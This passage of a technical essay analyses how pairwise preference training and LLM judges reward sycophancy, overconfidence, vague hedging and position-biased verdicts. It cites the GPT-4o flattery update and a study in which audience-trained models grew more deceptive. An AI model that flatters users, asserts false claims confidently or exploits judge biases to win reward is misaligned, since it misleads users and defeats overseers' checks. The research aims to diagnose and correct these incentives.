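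A win rate also can't exceed 1, which limits how much an outstanding correction can gain. In the example with scores of 0, 1 and 3, starting from 50% endorsement, the two methods give:

| τ | Endorsement under reward maximisation | Endorsement in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 56% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 18% |

Reward maximisation starts to favour corrections once τ falls below about 1.1, and the game does so below about 0.19. The same τ is a stronger restraint in the game, so the lower threshold doesn't mean that the game favours flattery more. Endorsement peaks at a similar level under both methods, 55% and 57%, before the excellent corrections take over.

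The pairwise format may also help against flattery in a way the formulas leave out. A user who rates a single flattering answer may have no reason to doubt it, but a correction shown beside it alerts the judge to the mistake. This works only when one of the answers contains a correction. Once self-play produces two flattering answers most of the time, judges can usually only choose between them.

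### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward. It subtracts λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, with

λ = max(0, τ · log(m₁/m₀)).

This is exactly enough to stop training from increasing endorsement on that prompt. Of all policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one training would otherwise produce. If every endorsing answer scores 0.4 more than every correction, λ is 0.4. If training would reduce endorsement anyway, λ is zero. A single λ can cover all prompts, but it then limits endorsement only on average.

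In the game, the corresponding penalty is the flattering answer's lead in win rate, which is 0.1 if there are only two answers and flattery wins 60% of votes. With more answers, m₁ and m₀ depend on the corrected equilibrium, so the formula for λ becomes an equation to solve, and the proof that the correction is minimal doesn't automatically apply.

The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to identify false beliefs, because penalising agreement with a user who is right would make answers worse. Shapira and colleagues warn that training could exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, an answer might support a false belief through a one-sided choice of facts without stating agreement. They did not test the minimal penalty in training, although they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced flattery under best-of-N. The penalty also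 does not remove any flattery already present in the reference policy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of flattery in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began a rollback to the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

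The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

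A small change of weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal subtracts 0.4 from a flattering answer and user ratings add 0.6. Flattery loses if ratings have less than 40% of the total weight and wins if they have more. The incentive is close to zero near that threshold, but under a weak penalty even a small advantage can make flattery much more common.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because users were among the judges. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and trusted the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests looked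 good.

The episode fits the view that flattery wins when users are the judges, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI didn't publish a version of the update trained without the user ratings. Those ratings also scored single answers, so this was not a pairwise game.

### How much flattery users want

Recent models still flatter, by widely varying amounts. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models about 3,300 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate at which models agreed when they should have objected ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. The newest models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers have since released successors.

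Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in all 14 models, by seven percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. We would expect this from a rule that depends on the user's beliefs, since the user's own profile makes those beliefs easier to guess.

Users seem to penalise a model that flatters less. Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one that put accuracy first, and two that flattered more, one mildly and one strongly. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer.

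| Version | Correct answers after pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% |

The accuracy-first version scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. Neither flattering version did significantly better than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so users may have disliked the tone of the disagreement rather than the disagreement itself.

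More flattery can put users off. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to flatter more, in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Users found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. By contrast, in earlier experiments described in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI again.

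Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation they like best. The best amount of padding in the earlier model is also finite. If flattery works the same way, models flatter moderately in equilibrium.

The market data are consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. But the pattern would look the same if developers were deliberately limiting sycophancy. Ratings of whole conversations may also differ from votes between two answers.

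### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models directly on pairwise votes from an audience. A model wrote two versions of a product pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post about a news story. GPT-4o-mini played twenty voters with different personalities, who each picked one version, and the model trained on the majority's choice. The voters saw the messages but not the product description, candidate biography or news article behind them, so they could not check the claims.

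The table gives results for the variant that also learned to predict the voters' comments. GPT-4o checked the sales messages for misrepresentation and the messages in the other two tasks for disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate against the starting model | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
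| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misconduct, which here also includes populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, rose in nine of ten cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. Human buyers chose the trained Llama model's pitches over the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result.

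The paper's headline figures somewhat exaggerate the trade-off. They are relative increases. For Qwen on social media, for example, disinformation rose 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another.

The results don't show that deception caused the wins. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won almost no additional votes, while Llama's posts won more votes even though they became less deceptive. Training may have favoured vivid, specific claims, some of which happened to be false. A direct test would have the same audience choose between two pitches that differ only in the false claim. The experiment also used only one round of training, so it can't show where repeated competition would settle. Pleasing a crowd is also related to flattery but not the same, since the messages did not respond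 to any one user's stated belief.

### Would better raters remove it?

One objection to all this is that flattery is a fault in the data, which better raters would remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some support. They measured how often the preferred answer in three sets of human votes was the more agreeable one, and describe the overall preference for agreement as weak. In many pairs, however, both answers were equally agreeable, and such votes can't reward flattery. Leaving them out gives:

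| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

A 59% win rate can have a substantial effect in equilibrium. If agreement alone accounted for it, the share of agreeable answers would rise from 10% to about 40% at τ = 0.05, compared with only about 15% for a 52% win rate. Much of this agreement is appropriate, however, because the user is often right.

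When the user made an invalid moral claim, the more agreeable answer won at least 62% of the untied pairs in Chatbot Arena but slightly less than half in Community Alignment. So the choice of raters can reverse the preference for agreement, which is consistent with the objection.

As a possible reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery does best when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to vote for answers that agree with it. Chatbot Arena works this way. Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so the comparison is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it.

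Replacing people with a language model does not by itself solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model against 20 of these sets of criteria and, for comparison, against 20 sets that favoured the opposite values.

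After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%, and the first group's rate was higher for all 20 values. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, as expected if the judge was rewarding agreement. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased flattery and others reduced it.

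Preference votes may not be the main source of flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured flattery at each stage of training in three open model families. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate example answers, flattery scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of the four increases were in the OLMo 3 family and none were in SmolLM3, so the effect probably depends on each developer's data and methods.

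Yang and colleagues did not study self-play, and a habit learned from examples can still be a best response to a judge. But their result limits what better raters can achieve under a KL penalty. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a model that flatters in half the cases where a user is wrong, and new raters prefer the correction in 55% of votes. At τ = 0.05, the equilibrium policy still flatters in 27% of those cases, or 12% if the raters prefer the correction in 60% of votes.

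## When does hedging win, and when does overconfidence?

A model that is unsure when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened can answer "Probably 1932, but I'm not certain" or "It opened during a period of rapid growth for the city." Both answers hedge, but the first gives the user a definite claim and a warning about how far to rely on it, while the second is too vague to be much use. Giving both sides without choosing has the same problem. Researchers often count these two kinds of hedging together. The grading guide in *Jagged Judges* (2026), for example, treats opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats all as hedging. The two kinds need separate analysis because a judge may penalize stated uncertainty and reward vagueness.

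### Assert or hedge

Suppose a model has one candidate answer and believes it with probability p. It can assert the answer plainly or mark its doubt. Assume that p is accurate, so answers believed with probability 0.7 are right 70% of the time. A judge that can check the facts prefers a correct assertion to a hedge 80% of the time, and a wrong assertion 10% of the time. (These payoffs, like those in the other worked examples below, are invented.) An assertion then beats a hedge with probability

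0.8·p + 0.1·(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7·p,

which is above one half when p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. Each question is a separate game, so the equilibrium policy asserts when the model is more than 57% sure and hedges when it is less sure.

If the judge can't check the answer, p no longer affects the best response. A judge that picks the confident answer 60% of the time makes assertion the best response even when the model is almost certainly wrong, and one that picks the balanced answer 60% of the time makes hedging the best response even when the model is certain. The table gives the equilibrium share of assertions under a KL penalty of τ = 0.05, for a reference policy that asserts half the time.

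| Model's belief p | Judge checks | Judge can't check, prefers confidence | Judge can't check, prefers balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 88% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 88% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 88% | 12% |

With the checking judge, a plain assertion is evidence that the model is right, because the model asserts more often when it is more likely to be right. With the other two judges, the model's tone carries no information about p.

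Most judges can probably check only some claims. If a judge checks half the questions and prefers confidence 60% of the time on the rest, the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.43. If it checks a fifth or fewer, asserting wins at every p. If the judge instead prefers balance when it can't check, the threshold rises to 0.71 when it checks half the questions, and hedging wins at every p when it checks a quarter or fewer. A modest preference for one tone can therefore decide the equilibrium for every question, including those the judge checks.

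### Judges that punish marked doubt

Early evidence suggested that judges prefer confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for expressions of uncertainty, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Raters preferred uncertain texts 9% less often than plain ones. The bias is small, and some of it may reflect quality, since the answers that expressed doubt may also have been worse.

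A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty 0.82, and openings that expressed doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a plain opening would beat a doubtful one more than 99% of the time. Correctness can't explain this preference, because the openings contain no answer to check.

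The reward model also scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones, so the best response to it is to leave out any mention of confidence. This still misleads users. In a trivia experiment, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that stressed certainty.

Expressions of doubt helped the same kind of user when they were accurate. Zhou and colleagues ran a version of the game in which the AI got half of its answers wrong and expressed doubt only on wrong ones. Participants, who could rely on an answer or look it up, made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants chose correctly in 76% of those 20 rounds and only 86% of the later ones, although the AI's wording was accurate again by then. Guessing without expressing doubt is therefore an exploit if answers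 are judged by whether they help users decide when to trust them.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of how expressions of uncertainty affect language models as judges. In its pairwise part, the judge chooses between a correct answer and a wrong one. The researchers added expressions of doubt without changing the content. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

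| Judge | Both answers plain | Only the correct answer hedged | Both answers hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 93.1% |

Hedging the correct answer lowered the rate at which judges chose it by 5 to 30 percentage points. When both answers were hedged, the judges were about as accurate as when both were plain, so hedging did not stop them from recognising the correct answer. They sometimes chose the wrong answer because it sounded more confident, and Llama-3-8B chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

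The stronger judges were less affected here, but expressions of doubt did affect GPT-4o in another part of the test, where it decided whether single answers were correct and could see a reference answer. It accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they expressed doubt. Human judges with the same reference answers were right about 87% of the time in both cases. That suggests people ignore tone when they can check the answer, though the comparison used only 100 questions. The raters behind Zhou and colleagues' datasets usually had no reference answer, which may explain why they favoured confidence.

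In the paper's most dramatic result, with Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers. Part of this drop may have been deserved, because an honest answer would not express doubt when the model's confidence is high.

Reward models also respond to confidence given as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The answers came from nearly 3,000 RewardBench pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. The reward model ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence copy 97% of the time for better answers and 87% of the time for worse ones. A model trained by DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, had a weaker preference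 for the high-confidence copy, choosing it 60% of the time for better answers and 59% for worse ones.

With both judges, high confidence is a best response at every p, because it wins more than half the time even on the worse answers. The preference for high confidence can also outweigh quality. ArmoRM chose the worse answer 59% of the time when that answer had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score, up from 8% without the scores.

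### Judges that reward vagueness and caveats

Vague answers did better with the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, and vagueness produced some of the models' worst errors. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. The pairs were answers to scientific questions, where users usually need a specific answer. In the exercise example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers the risk of diabetes. The vague one reads, "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

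Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters penalise them less in the training data. This could also explain why judges treat expressions of doubt differently from vagueness. "I'm not sure" draws attention to an answer's weakness, while a vague answer can sound confident and gives the judge nothing definite to refute. A vague answer can also avoid contradicting the user.

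If vagueness is available, marked doubt can disappear even when the judge checks facts. Suppose the checking judge in the earlier example prefers a vague answer to a marked hedge 60% of the time. It prefers a correct assertion to a vague answer 65% of the time and a wrong assertion 15% of the time, so asserting beats vagueness when

0.15 + 0.5·p > 0.5,

or when p exceeds 0.7. The equilibrium policy then asserts above 0.7 and stays vague below it. Marking doubt would have been the best response below 0.57, but vagueness now beats it at every p. A developer who saw only plain claims and vague answers might conclude that the judge couldn't check anything.

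More recent work has also found judges that reward cautious wording. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) took 96 answers to questions about images, changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", and added an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three language models scored both versions.

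| Judge | Original score | Score with added phrases | Original answers judged to contain hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 64% |

Liang and colleagues interpret the higher scores as a bias towards linguistic style. But the preference for caution may have been justified, because the judges considered most of the original answers wrong in some respect. In the assert-or-hedge game, a checking judge also prefers hedges when fewer than 57% of assertions are right. Adding the phrases to correct and incorrect answers separately would help distinguish the two explanations. The new opening may also account for some of the gain.

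The preference carried over into training. In a set of comparisons labelled by language models, preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, a seven-billion-parameter model used 2.3 times as many hedging expressions as before, and "seems to be" appeared 4.1 times as often. Preferred answers may have been longer, which alone would raise their count of hedging expressions, but the trained model clearly learned the wording.

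These results seem to contradict EMBER, but the judges are newer, the task is different, and "appears to be" is a milder hedge than "I'm not sure". No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear whether judges have come to like hedging or have always accepted its milder forms.

Judges also differ from one another. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. They disagreed partly because they weighted the attributes differently. Two judges that agree on which answer is more cautious can therefore produce opposite equilibria in the game, one with hedging and the other with overconfidence.

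Judges agreed much less about facts. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. So many judges can't reliably tell which answer is right on these pairs, and their preferences about tone can influence their votes more.

### What current models do

Models seldom hedge, even when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions, and 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging was still a poor guide to errors. Given one right and one wrong answer, judging by the hedging would identify the wrong one only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

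The researchers also removed a key detail from each question, so "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7% of cases. When they answered, they were right only 48% of the time, yet more than three quarters of those answers contained no hedge. At that level of accuracy, the checking judge in the example would on average have preferred hedged answers.

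Judges that favour confidence could have produced this behaviour, but the study doesn't identify its cause. The models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. A length penalty during training could have the same effect, because qualifications make answers longer.

When models do hedge, the same phrase doesn't always reflect the same confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, instructed 13 models to mark uncertainty. They estimated each model's confidence in a sentence by sampling further answers and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged this confidence for each phrase, such as "I think". For GPT-5, the average for a phrase was off by 0.11 on new questions of the same kind and by 0.26 on other tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 0.08 and 0.12.

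Most models appeared to rank the phrases consistently across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A judge that ignores the choice between "perhaps" and "probably" may therefore lose little information. But if judges ignore or penalize such words, training does not reward models for using them more precisely.

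How cautious models are depends heavily on context. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same statistical relationships in academic prompts and in requests for practical advice. The models kept appropriate caution about cause and effect in 91.7–100% of answers to the academic prompts, but in only 6.7–18.3% of answers to the requests for advice. So they could recognise the problem but usually didn't mention it to people who might act on the answer. An equilibrium policy would behave this way if judges valued caution in academic answers and decisiveness in advice. A model that imitated how people write in each setting would also behave this way, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

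*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026) studied models' explanations of data from personal sensors. Instructions to stay within the evidence made the models' language more careful and reduced unsupported explanations, but did not eliminate them. The paper concludes that "hedging is not equivalent to grounding". A judge that rewards cautious wording may therefore get it without getting better-supported claims.

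### Grading that makes honesty pay

School exams involve the same choice between asserting and hedging. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess has some chance of a point and "I don't know" has none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that abstaining is never optimal under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", and on the tenth, such an answer may score lower than one with factual errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a version of the argument in *Nature* in 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

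The 2025 paper proposes that tests announce a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3 points, and a target of 0.9 a penalty of 9.

A pairwise judge implicitly sets such a target. In the first example, a correct assertion wins 30 percentage points more often than an even split, and a wrong one 40 points less often. The penalty for a mistake is therefore 4/3 of the reward for a correct answer, which corresponds to a target of 4/7. For a question about a drug dose, a user might want a target of 0.99, and the judge would have to penalize wrong assertions far more heavily than it rewards correct ones. ArmoRM instead rewarded high confidence even in the worse answers.

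A confidence target only determines whether the model should answer or abstain. To reward the right degree of confidence, one can ask the model for the probability q that its answer is correct and grade q with a proper scoring rule, under which the best policy is to report the probability it actually assigns. One such rule is the Brier score, where the penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

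Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined this charge with the usual reward for correctness. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

For an answer that is right with probability p, this score averages p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when the stated confidence q equals p, so honest confidence is best. The average is then p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model also has no reason to give a worse answer. At p = 0.6, an honest report scores 0.36 on average, and claiming certainty scores 0.20.

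Not every proper scoring rule works in this combination. Under a logarithmic rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, scores an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A wrong answer stated with zero confidence scores 0, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

Damani and colleagues at MIT trained the model Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and, for comparison, with a reward for correctness alone. They trained one version on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. They trained another on mathematics problems. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

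| Training and test questions | Error before training | Error, correctness reward | Error, calibration reward | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics, tested on five other datasets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 52.5% | 50.9% |

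The calibration reward greatly reduced calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* (MIT EECS, 2026), the university's account of the work, reports a reduction of up to 90% and quotes a co-author as saying that ordinary training "actively hurts" calibration. Ordinary training did so on unfamiliar datasets, but it reduced the error on the kinds of questions used in training, perhaps because the models became more accurate while remaining confident.

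The improvement came mainly from the reward. Prompting the ordinary HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. But its error was still substantial on unfamiliar tasks, and it could give high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

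Leng and colleagues corrected their reward models in a simpler way. One method retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. On school mathematics problems, it lowered the calibration error of a Llama model by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. A second method leaves the reward model alone and adds

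2·(r̂ − r̄)·(s − 0.5)

to the reward, where r̂ is the answer's score without its stated confidence, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This also reduced calibration error, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The bonus changes in a straight line with s, so full confidence is best whenever the model expects to beat the average, and zero confidence is best whenever it doesn't. The method rewards confidence in the right direction but not to the right degree.

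### Why a vote is not a proper scoring rule

A bare pairwise vote has a similar fault, even when the judge knows the truth. Suppose two players give the same answer with different levels of confidence. The judge votes for the more confident player if the answer is right and for the less confident one if it is wrong. If the answer has a 0.6 probability of being right, a player who claims certainty beats an honest player 60% of the time. In equilibrium, both players claim 100% confidence whenever that probability is above one half and 0% whenever it is below.

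Honest players lose because the vote records which player came closer to the truth, but not by how much. Under the Brier score, raising one's confidence from 60% to 100% lowers the penalty by 0.16 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.64 if the answer is wrong. In the vote, the same exaggeration gains one win if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong.

A judge whose votes reflect the size of the difference would do better. If its preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with Brier scores as the answers' scores, claiming certainty beats an honest forecast of 60% in only 46% of comparisons. If each difference in score counts 20 times as much, claiming certainty wins 58% and exaggeration is again the better strategy. Random errors in the votes don't discourage exaggeration, because they shrink a majority without reversing it.

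A larger problem is that judges often don't know the truth. Damani and colleagues could calculate their reward because they trained on questions with known answers. When a judge can't check the answer to an open question, it sees only the stated confidence, so the payoff it gives can't depend on whether that confidence was justified.

Developers could add a Brier penalty to the vote on questions where they know the answer, but it would deter large exaggerations more easily than small ones. Suppose claiming certainty raises a model's win rate by ten percentage points, whatever its actual confidence. For a model that is 60% sure, the claim increases the expected penalty by 0.16, so a weight above 0.625 removes the incentive. For a model that is 90% sure, the increase is only 0.01, and the weight would have to exceed 10.

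## What does position bias do to the game?

A policy normally can't choose whether its answer appears first, so it has no way to exploit a judge that favours the first answer. Position bias still damages the game, because the mathematics of self-play assumes that the order of the answers makes no difference.

### How a slot effect breaks the game

Suppose answer y is better than y′ by 0.4 in log-odds, so that an even-handed judge would prefer it 60% of the time. The actual judge also adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. (These figures, and those in the other worked examples below, are invented.)

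| Order | Log-odds of y | Chance that y wins |
|---|---|---|
| y first | 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 | 92% |
| y second | 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 | 17% |

Suppose a training program measures every win rate by putting the answer it is evaluating first, and y beats y′ 92% of the time while y′ beats y 83% of the time. The two rates should add up to 100%, but they add up to 175%. An answer even beats an identical copy of itself 88% of the time. With these payoffs, both players can gain at once, so the game is no longer constant-sum.

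Much of the theory depends on that sum. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, it reduces the two players' equilibrium equations to one, so training needs only a single policy. Liu and colleagues use it to prove that if two different policies are in equilibrium with each other, each is also in equilibrium with a copy of itself. Neither argument works for a judge with an uncorrected slot effect.

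Position bias can also distort training more directly. Self-play with SPPO reinforces answers that win more than half of their comparisons, which should mean they are better than average. But if the judge is always given the evaluated answer first, the average win rate is about 88%, so nearly every sampled answer passes the 50% threshold. The updates then push up the probability of all of them, at the expense of answers the model didn't sample.

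### Averaging the two orders

Choosing the order at random fixes this, as does asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results. In the example, y then wins 54% of the time and y′ wins 46%. The payoffs add up to 1 again, and an answer wins half the time against a copy of itself.

The slot effect has shrunk y's win rate from 60% to 54%, but y is still ahead. This holds for a slot effect of any size. If θ is y's true advantage and β is the slot effect, the averaged win rate is

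[σ(θ + β) + σ(θ − β)] / 2,

which is above one half exactly when θ is positive. An answer that beat every rival before still does, and the unpenalised equilibrium still consists of that answer. By the earlier test, then, a slot effect with randomised order is noise. In this case it shrinks y's lead as much as flipping 29% of the votes at random would.

Under a KL penalty, the shrinkage slows the spread of other exploits. The exploit that rose from 10% of answers to 45% in the earlier example would reach only 21% with this slot effect. Real improvements also spread more slowly for the same reason, so the slowdown doesn't justify keeping a biased judge.

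Unlike uniform noise, position bias shrinks narrow leads proportionally more than wide ones, so it could change a mixed equilibrium. In the earlier cycle of concise, padded and flattering answers, the equilibrium shares change only slightly, from 17%, 50% and 33% to 16%, 51% and 33%.

Asking in both orders is better than choosing the order at random for each vote. At a threshold of two standard errors, distinguishing y's 54% from an even split takes about 550 votes in random order, but only about 240 if exactly half the votes use each order. Using both orders also makes the slot effect measurable. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge's log-odds in the two orders are enough to separate its preference from its slot effect, while the log-odds in one order are not. Here, half the sum of 2.4 and −1.6 gives the true advantage of 0.4, and half the difference gives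 the slot effect of 2. Averaging log-odds instead of win rates would restore the original 60%. In practice, judges usually return only a choice, so estimating the log-odds takes many comparisons.

### How large slot effects are

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* had four judges compare roughly equal-length summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders with the article before the summaries, and again with the article after them. The table shows how often a judge chose the same slot in both orders, and so picked a different summary when the order changed.

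| Judge | Article before: first slot twice | Article before: second slot twice | Article after: first slot twice | Article after: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

Swapping the summaries changed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. These figures somewhat overstate the effect of position, because a judge that chose at random would also pick the same slot twice half the time. The imbalance between the slots is better evidence of position bias. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked one slot both times on 52% of pairs and the other on 1%, which can hardly be chance. GPT-OSS-120b's 11% and 12% may be ordinary inconsistency.

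The direction of the bias depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, so DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first slot in one layout and the second in the other. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's slot effect once and subtract it from then on.

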